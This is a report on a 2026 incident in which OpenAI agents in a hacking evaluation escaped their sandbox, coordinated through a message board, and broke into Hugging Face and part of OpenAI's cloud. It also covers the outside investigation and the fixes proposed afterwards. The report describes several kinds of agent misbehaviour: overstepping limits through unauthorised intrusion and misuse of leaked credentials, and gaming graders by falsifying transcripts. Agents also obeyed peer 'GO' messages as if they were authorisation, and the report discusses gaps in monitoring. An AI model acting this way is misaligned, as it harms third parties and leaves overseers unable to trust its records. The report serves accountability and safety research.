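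On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. But on 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud. OpenAI may have meant only attacks on outsiders, but it did not say so. The public learned of the internal takeover at Black Hat on 5 August.

The August report is in one respect less complete than the July update about the other services. It describes the program on Modal and an account at a storage company in detail, but it omits the July update's total of four accounts and gives no specifics about the two that the agents had only read.

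It does reveal an episode that the earlier statements had mentioned only indirectly, if at all. On 26 May, agents working on an unrelated task found six Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed online. They used such tokens to create a repository and set up relays on Hugging Face's site, through which they could reach the rest of the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in. But its agents were misusing other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the attack, and OpenAI does not say when it discovered this or when it told the account owners.

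### The two final reports compared

| | Hugging Face's timeline | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Sample commands from the attack, with secrets removed | Descriptions of the methods, with almost no code |
| Log evidence | About 17,600 actions, and how the investigators recovered them | About 70 timed events and some charts of behaviour in training, but no log extracts |
| Dates covered | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July |
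| Parties | OpenAI named; the cloud company only described in the summary | JFrog, Modal and others named; the storage company appears as "Organization 1" |
| Prompt given to the agents | None; Hugging Face inferred the task from their actions | None |

Of the two accounts, Hugging Face's timeline is more useful to network defenders. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reproduced several of its commands and called it "a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". Elastic, which sells security software, drew on the timeline for a guide to detecting similar attacks.

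Even so, Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, carries a notice that the company has removed or generalised credentials, server names and indicators. Researchers criticised Anthropic for withholding indicators in 2025, but the omission did less harm here. OpenAI had shut the agents down by late July, so nobody needed a list of addresses to find an active intruder. A list would still have helped other companies check whether the same agents had visited them. Without one, they have to rely on OpenAI's own search, which found only "limited instances" of access to third parties.

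OpenAI had the agents' chains of thought, which Hugging Face could not obtain. It reviewed them at length and reports that models wrote openly about trying to trick the automatic graders, but it quotes none of that reasoning. The only agent message it quotes word for word is the note of 12 May, and it describes its other example as hypothetical. Readers learned more from Redwood Research, whose report with METR paraphrases agents' reasoning and counts about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

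OpenAI also does not publish the instructions that the agents received. In July it said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". In August it described the system prompts it uses to evaluate research models as lightweight and generic. Neither description shows whether anyone had told the agents to stay inside the sandbox. If someone had, they disobeyed an instruction; if not, they pursued a goal by means that nobody had ruled out, which is still dangerous but suggests a simpler remedy. OpenAI claims that its production prompts and tools make such behaviour over 100 times rarer, but this is also hard to interpret without the prompt it used for comparison.

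OpenAI's account is much better on dates. Its table runs from the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory, on 20 April, to the deletion of their last administrator account three months later. It has one conspicuous gap, between 09:16 on 13 July and the alert at 12:03 on 19 July. OpenAI calls the entries key events, so the gap doesn't mean that the agents did nothing for six days. ExploitGym was still active on 19 July, but outsiders have no account of what happened in between.

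Both companies date the agents' entry into Hugging Face's systems to 11 July, but they seem to disagree about when the agents gained access to their base, an outside machine on Modal. According to Dubach, the first command with full administrator rights that Hugging Face recovered from that machine dates from 04:01 on 9 July. In OpenAI's table, agents first ran code there at 08:30 and first had such rights at 11:34. Hugging Face's earlier time may be more accurate, because the company worked from logs it had retrieved from the machine. The difference does not affect the main story.

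OpenAI's decision not to name Organization 1 has more practical consequences, because people who downloaded files from an affected account there at the time can't check what they got without knowing the company's name. Agents used the account from 9 to 13 July with leaked credentials. They stored stolen data and attack files in it, and some of this material was publicly accessible until OpenAI began removing it on about 20 July. An agent also added a new label to an existing collection of software images, the ready-made packages that people download and run. OpenAI found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond that account. It said in July that it was notifying service owners directly, which may have covered the account's owner but would not reach other people who had used its files.

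### The flaws in Artifactory

The clearest independent check on OpenAI's account came from JFrog. Willison reported that by 28 July JFrog had released a new version of Artifactory, with release notes listing eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff. Companies running Artifactory could see what was wrong and install the new version. Researchers could compare the old code with the new and confirm that the flaws were real without having to trust OpenAI.

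The CVEs support OpenAI's claim that a widely used product had previously unknown flaws. They are weaker evidence about the incident itself, because a CVE record does not establish who used a flaw or when, and OpenAI had said on 28 July that its models identified some of the Artifactory flaws during the review after the incident. In its August report, OpenAI gives a CVE number for only one of the flaws, CVE-2026-66384, which an agent used to try to plant a false file in OpenAI's own systems. It gives none for the flaw that let agents onto the internet on 8 July, so readers have to match that flaw and the others to CVEs by description.

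JFrog needed time to fix Artifactory, which justifies some of OpenAI's early silence. OpenAI reported the first flaw on 6 July, and JFrog released a corrected version within about three weeks, well inside the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows. Naming Artifactory during that period would have put its other users at risk. But on 21 July OpenAI partly identified it by telling the public that the flaw was in a program that acts as "a proxy and cache for package registries", a description that fits few programs. CERT/CC advises against this sort of partial disclosure. OpenAI could have referred only to "third-party software" for another week.

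### The criticisms and OpenAI's reasons

Some early critics mainly wanted corroboration. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from a group that monitors attacks on the internet, advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until it was independently confirmed. That was sensible advice on 21 July. Hugging Face's timeline later confirmed much of the account, and it did not make the attack look any less serious than OpenAI had said. SANS ISC also judged that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its individual moves were familiar, and this judgement has held up better. Hugging Face reached much the same conclusion, adding that a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses.

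Other critics complained of missing facts. At the end of July, Fortune pointed out that key dates were missing, and Willison was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had escaped. OpenAI said in its defence that its investigation was unfinished and that a technical report would follow. The report came out fairly quickly, 38 days after the alert of 19 July, whereas Cloudflare took ten weeks to report on a much smaller break-in.

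In a statement that OpenAI included in its announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation but wrote that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The remark is partly self-interested, because Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models openly. But his company acted on it six days later by publishing its detailed reconstruction of the attack.

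Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. If the model had come from a Chinese company, he wrote, "this would be an international crisis". He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment and spread across the early internet. His complaint is mainly about accountability, but it is connected to disclosure because any case against OpenAI would depend heavily on what its staff knew and when.

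That is also where the August report is weakest. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) credited it with one important new fact and some good practical steps. But he "came away disappointed" and found that it left most of his main questions unanswered and included little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture.

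The text supports his claim. OpenAI does not explain what the team that saw the message board in late May did about it. It gives no reason for the advice on 27 June to let the test continue or for resuming cyber tests on 7 July, two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over a server. Cloudflare, by contrast, explained in 2024 why its staff had left some stolen credentials in use. OpenAI's report has very few explanations of this kind, which help other companies learn which mistakes to avoid.

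OpenAI explained that the report "focuses on the technical lessons learned" and that it was separately reviewing how it responds to incidents of this type. Publishing technical findings before a slower review of people's decisions is reasonable, but OpenAI set no date for that review and did not commit to publishing it.

OpenAI may also have withheld the transcripts to protect trade secrets, although it does not give this reason in the report. Full transcripts might reveal how the company trains its models. They would probably also contain Hugging Face's passwords and answers to the benchmark, which OpenAI would have to remove. These are fair grounds for withholding most of the transcripts, but poor grounds for withholding a few edited passages of the agents' reasoning, or the prompt if it was as generic as OpenAI suggests.

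Legal risk probably explains more, though this too is an inference. Two days before the report came out, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Any admission about who ignored which warning could become evidence. OpenAI also says it retained outside experts, including CrowdStrike, "to assist counsel". Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers because a court may then treat the findings as confidential. Cloudflare had published CrowdStrike's conclusions after a break-in at Cloudflare. OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike to validate key findings but does not report the result.

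## The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

On 26 August 2026, the day OpenAI published its technical report, three outside researchers published an account of the break-in. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The third, from Redwood Research, joined under a contract with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on how the agents worked together and why they attacked Hugging Face. It quotes from the agents' chains of thought, which neither company did.

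### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening, expecting one two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a partial copy of the agents' message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, which reached them late on the last day. They warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the material was.

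On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI went ahead with the existing data, saying that reconstructing the full record would take much longer, but invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They then picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could find the author of only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and this search evidently missed most of the participants.

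For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it found through a simple search for agents that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators estimated that these agents accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's traffic, although many transcripts had small pieces missing. Nearly everything of value in the published report depends on this last set. The investigators did not work out the order of events on the board, or discover that agents had altered some transcripts, until the third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have chosen not to.

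METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's commercial model, because three people could not read all the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and the board held more than 70,000 messages and files. AI agents searched the transcripts, picked out passages for the investigators to read and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI switched off the model's cyber safeguards after they hindered the work, as other models' safeguards had hindered Hugging Face's in July.

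*OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) focuses on the investigators' warning that this reliance on AI could weaken the inquiry. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a more worrying case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness, because other agents had approved the submission.

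GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the attackers, so the investigators were relying on a model to help judge its own conduct. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model would have removed this conflict of interest but probably not the ordinary errors, which more time would have helped with. The investigators ran 12 searches across all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. For three of these, including the search for agents evading security checks, they did not have time to take in much of the resulting analysis.

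### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part.

According to the first reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* from late July, the agents' goal was to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers.

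ExploitGym gives each agent a program with one specified flaw. The agent must submit a piece of hidden text, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not lead to the flag. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a short summary with the same title, that they took less than four hours to develop a method that produced the right flag for any task.

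The agents did not simply hand the flags in, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong route. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find out from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks with the flags they already had.

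Some agents instead wanted solutions to particular tasks, or login credentials that the others could use. But the main motive matters in practice, because a lab that believed the first reports might respond by securing its answer files, which would have made no difference here. Removing the impossible tasks might well have helped. The original explanation has persisted, though. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, summarised the new findings a day after they came out and still wrote that the agents had attacked "to obtain the answers".

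The investigators also learned some of what the agents had been told to do, which OpenAI's report left open. The instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. So the agents broke an explicit rule about how to solve the task, which is different from an order to stay inside the sandbox.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

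The investigators could not explain how the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 identified in the analysis as the attack's main coordinators. Hugging Face did not shut out the rest until the next day. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed the runs. If so, Hugging Face's defenders faced a much weaker attack on 13 July than they otherwise would have. OpenAI's system records would presumably show what happened, but the investigators could not search them directly.

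### Altered transcripts

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the automatic scorer. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, a news article on calls for regulation, goes further than the evidence when it describes the agents as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers, because the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by humans.

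Even so, a person who reads an altered transcript sees the same false entries as a scorer. Investigators of ordinary break-ins know that an intruder may edit the logs on a machine it controls, so they look for a second record that the intruder could not reach. Labs now have the same reason to distrust records of their own agents. Wijk and colleagues could compare the transcripts with the message board and with the agents' chains of thought, which the agents did not seem interested in disguising. Hugging Face's server logs are a better check on the attack itself because they show which commands arrived.

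The message board is imperfect evidence too. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, one day after the agents' attack on OpenAI's own cloud. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in the meantime, but could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from that day. OpenAI had already erased an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the server, before it knew that its agents would attack anyone.

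### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered. It ran from 26 June, when OpenAI says a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, to 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

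The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had received;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed their actions;
- whether they collaborated.

OpenAI requested the seventh question, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, and the impossible tasks show that the design did contribute. It was also the only question that could shift some of the responsibility from OpenAI to the people who wrote the test.

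The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Where it did so, the investigators tried to agree on wording telling readers roughly what was missing. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The private version of their report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how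 it trained and used the main model.

The research prototype accounted for about 95 percent of the attacking agents, but the investigators could not run it. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test their explanation in the most direct way, by giving the same model tasks it could solve, or clearer instructions, and seeing whether it still cheated.

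OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its own report but did not show them the report before publication. Their remit did not include checking the report's claims, so their work is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

### How independent the investigation was

The three investigators also disclosed that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They wrote in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive claims. They changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

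Few auditors are so candid, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. The numbers are probably the most reliable part of the report, because the investigators describe how they obtained them and several are embarrassing for OpenAI.

Jackson and Ford called the new details "scary" and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Some readers refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the text and would decide whether to invite METR again. Others asked why the investigation had not covered the agents' attack on OpenAI itself.

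In reply to such criticism, METR and Redwood can point to the access OpenAI gave them. It let outsiders into a live investigation, handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and made nine researchers available for questions. Wijk and colleagues say this "sets an excellent precedent". METR and Redwood also published under their own names, whereas CrowdStrike's conclusions about the same incident remain with OpenAI. Without their work, the public would not know how many agents took part and would probably still have the motive wrong.

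Both sides have a point. The findings about the agents deserve to be called independent, since the investigators worked from the original transcripts and pressed for more until they could show that the set was nearly complete, but the choice of subject does not. All seven questions concern the models or the test, not the people who ran them. The investigators had no mandate to ask about the decisions to continue testing on 27 June and resume it on 7 July, which OpenAI had not explained. The precedent could do harm if labs learn that an inquiry into their models' behaviour is enough to satisfy people who wanted an inquiry into the company.

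### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn shows how much the terms can affect what the public learns, although METR was reviewing risk rather than investigating an incident. In August 2026 Anthropic had published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR using a fuller internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

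They were inclined to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for showing outsiders private material, even if they can publish only their conclusions.

Anthropic widened METR's access in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see this material and report their conclusions. Anthropic was also in early discussions with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

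The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. The new terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

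METR was still willing to publish an inconvenient judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can do little to check that view because so much of the evidence is secret.

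Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had described this problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the science of these risks is too young for the public to depend on auditors' private judgment, since nobody has settled how to measure them. Investigating a break-in is easier because the investigators are establishing past events and the victim often has its own evidence.

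### Proposals for an air-crash model

In July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR had asked AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. Companies would still decide whether to take part.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a legal duty instead. In a *Guardian* article that Common Dreams quotes, they called for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

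| | METR's July proposal | The August investigation | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agents' behaviour, its causes in training and the planned fixes | The agents' behaviour, between dates that OpenAI chose | The technical facts and the company's conduct |
| Models | Investigators run them and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model | Staff and resources to examine the systems involved |
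| Records | Full transcripts, and searches of the training data | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Power to compel documents |
| People | Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Power to compel testimony |

Subpoena power, the legal power to demand documents and testimony, would have mattered most in choosing what to investigate. OpenAI eventually supplied most of the transcripts the investigators wanted, but only an official with subpoena power could have insisted on questioning its staff about 27 June. Witnesses who are compelled to testify may be more guarded than researchers who volunteer to help, especially when state attorneys general are also making demands. Congress could reduce that problem by keeping an investigator's findings out of lawsuits.

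The comparison with aviation works less well for access to evidence. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident, but a lab can destroy the equivalent evidence during a routine repair, as OpenAI did with the earlier message board. A duty to preserve records would therefore have to begin before anyone knew of any harm. However, a lab that keeps its model can run it repeatedly under different conditions, which crash investigators cannot do with a crashed plane. An agency with the power to require this could learn things about causes that aviation investigators usually can't. It would need a large computing budget and preferably a model from a different company to read the records.

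Arnold and Llerena accept that the law should protect certain confidential information from publication, probably including OpenAI's training methods. But an official investigator would now apply the rule, and could quote as much of the agents' reasoning as the public needed, within limits set by Congress. The investigator would not have to preserve a company's goodwill to be allowed into the next investigation.

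Arnold and Llerena want investigations to open only on clear triggers, but these are harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. A plane crash is obvious, whereas OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An official investigator would therefore depend on companies to detect and report incidents promptly. Crash investigations often take more than a year, and a lab may replace a model several times in that period, so an AI investigator would also have to work faster.

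METR said in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation established those facts well. No full investigation has followed yet, and Arnold and Llerena say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to carry one out.

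## OpenAI's engineering explanation of the break-in and its critics

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a blog post alongside its technical report. In the report, OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. It then breaks the event down into repairable engineering faults in isolation, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. Alignment training is the part of a model's training meant to make it act as its developers intend.

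Some security practitioners think OpenAI overemphasizes the novelty of the break-in, because ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents. Some alignment researchers think the company says too little about the agents' motives, which better precautions would not change.

### How OpenAI explains the agents' behaviour

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test, were impossible, the agents could work on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments.

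OpenAI's own figures suggest that these events were closely connected. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find and use the board. An agent that is stuck and has plenty of time will explore its surroundings, which is how agents found the board. OpenAI chose two of the conditions itself by setting the budgets and training its models to persist, so the combination may be less rare than it implies.

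METR and Redwood Research estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, compared with OpenAI's figure of 22 percent. Both could be right if models sometimes captured the hidden text in an impossible task without using the specified flaw.

OpenAI traces the agents' habits to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had unrestricted control of the machine, used this to change the time, and was rewarded. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research prototype that led the attack.

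The prototype had also trained while agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet through Artifactory, OpenAI's package server. OpenAI mentions this only in passing, but it may explain why agents built a new board so soon after staff wiped the old one, since rebuilding a server does not remove what a model has learned.

The two documents differ on the agents' goal. In the report, OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions online. OpenAI's blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that most already had the right answer and feared that the scorer would reject it, which is close to what METR and Redwood found. The post also quotes more than a dozen fragments of the agents' reasoning.

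### The promised repairs

| Area | Stated failure | Promised change | Figure that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents with no direct internet access got online through a shared service | Stronger sandboxes, two independent layers of network control, and no indirect route online for high-risk work | None |
| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests | Monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | A goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detection |
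| Alignment training | Training rewarded some forbidden methods, and agents rarely gave up | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and practice in distrusting unauthorised instructions | None |
| Incident response | Staff did not respond to or escalate early warnings well enough | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | For the most severe alerts, a pause unless staff can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes |

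It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI had finished by August. The report has six lists headed "Changes made", but five of them begin with something OpenAI says it is doing, such as narrowing network access or building on existing tests. None has a completion date. OpenAI did take emergency measures on 20 July, when it required stronger sandboxes for all work in the affected research environment and cut off the environment's access to Artifactory, which it later removed altogether.

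The plan's most useful figure is its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, because anyone can apply it to the events of July. On 19 July a security tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, at 14:43 according to OpenAI's table, and created an administrator account. A pause at 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert, would have prevented both. However, OpenAI describes the limit as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the alert came from a different kind of tool.

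Thirty minutes is also a long time for agents working at this speed. On 11 July they posted Hugging Face's stolen passwords to their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining them. If an alert takes half an hour to reach staff and they take the full half hour to assess it, the agents have an hour to act before the assessment is finished.

The 27 June alert is a harder case for the new rule. The alert was genuine, and the staff on call understood what the agents were doing but let the test continue. Read literally, the new rule would have required them to pause it, but the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still developing its framework for rating severity. Staff who thought the message board unimportant in June might have given it a low rating under the new system too. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, which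 would leave less to the judgment of on-call staff.

OpenAI promises "clear, severity-based thresholds" in alignment training for intervening when a model misbehaves, but it doesn't publish them. OpenAI could publish a simple measure for each new model, suggested by the 198 unsolved tasks: how often the model reports being stuck and stops, and how often it starts looking for a way around the rules.

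### Would current safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI makes two prominent claims about what its existing safeguards would have done. The first is that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. The only published evidence is OpenAI's statement that the monitors were "very effective" when it ran them on records of the incident. OpenAI does not say there which action would have triggered the alert, or when.

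The timing of the alarm matters to other victims. Agents first got online through the rebuilt server about three days before they obtained Hugging Face's passwords, and they took over a Modal customer's program about 44 hours before. An alarm 25 hours before they obtained the passwords would have been too late for that customer. OpenAI may be stating its result cautiously, but readers can't tell without knowing when the alarm would have gone off.

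OpenAI also says that, for its review of past runs, it used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitor's recall, the share of real cases it catches. That is a sensible way to search old records. But if the monitor behind the claim had the same improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

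Monitoring also depends on an accurate record. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected what its graders or monitors read, but METR and Redwood found false entries in some transcripts. OpenAI does not explain how both could be true, though the monitors may read a separate, untouched copy.

Even a perfect alarm would only have alerted someone, as the alarm on 27 June did. OpenAI's claim supports earlier detection, which is valuable, but whether that would have prevented the attack depends on how staff would have responded.

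The second claim is that agents' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings that customers get. These settings include a system prompt (standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) and a harness (the software through which it uses tools). OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's settings in one part of the report and to those of Codex, its programming agent, in another. It describes the experiments as preliminary in the second passage, but not in the first or in the blog post.

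OpenAI does not report the number of trials behind the figure, how often agents misbehaved before the change, or which model it tested. It created the test after the incident and had stopped using the research prototype by 25 July, so unless it worked very quickly, it probably tested a different model from the one that led the attack.

The effect of a hundredfold reduction depends heavily on the starting rate. If half of all agents would attack other systems under the research settings, the reduction would leave one in 200, or about six of the 1,200 agents that used the main message board. Six agents that can share what they find may be enough for a break-in, since on 10 July a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. The same reduction would be much more reassuring to a customer running one agent on one task.

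OpenAI adds that the filters on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is believable but not very helpful, because OpenAI has to switch those filters off for such tests. Monitoring, however, can run without changing the result, and the only reason OpenAI gives for leaving it off these tests is its earlier focus on agents used for internal programming.

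### Old methods for a new problem

OpenAI presented the break-in as something new but maintained that established security measures still mattered. In late July a spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident" and promised a technical report (Fortune, 2026). At the Black Hat conference on 5 August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff described a "watershed moment for computer security". Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that he also argued in the talk that agents are limited by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can reach. Long-established measures, such as dividing up networks and giving each user only the access they need, were therefore still vital, he said.

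OpenAI treats the agents' influence on one another in a similar way. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" This resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it will obey them. In both cases, an agent mistakes text it reads for an order from someone with the authority to give one. OpenAI's remedy is to train models further, with exercises that teach them to distrust such instructions.

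Jingxuan He, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley who helped build ExploitGym, called for formal proof that a model cannot break out of its test, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never passing on a forbidden request. This is stronger than testing, which can only sample what an attacker might try. But a proof covers only the system and property specified in it. In early July, OpenAI blocked the route agents had used to become administrators of Artifactory. Even with a correct proof that this route was closed, agents would still have got online by another route on 8 July.

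These examples don't establish a trend in how AI companies talk about risk. Most come from one company within about five weeks of one incident, and OpenAI used both kinds of language from the start. Security engineers have also long broken down attacks into weaknesses and repairs, so it is unsurprising that OpenAI's did the same.

### The case that ordinary isolation was missing

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the break-in was a failure of security operations. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared service that was connected to the network, which Horatau calls a classic mistake. Designers of web browsers and other modern sandboxes assume that an attacker will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

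Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents never needed access to a live package service. They could have asked a person or another agent for software, which would appear in a folder they could read but not change. This would have been slower, a drawback given the very large scale of OpenAI's tests, but it would have removed the shared service that agents used both to communicate and to get online.

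OpenAI says the agents used previously unknown flaws to defeat a sandbox that it had "tested and validated". It says its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". The unknown flaws explain only part of what happened. By OpenAI's own account, agents built the first message board without exploiting any flaw, using a login that OpenAI had given to all of them. On 19 July they took over one of OpenAI's machines through a Linux flaw that was already public.

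OpenAI may also have understood more at the time than this defence suggests. The Stack quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been "warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident". In any case, OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory, and the rebuilt server kept them off the internet for less than 47 hours.

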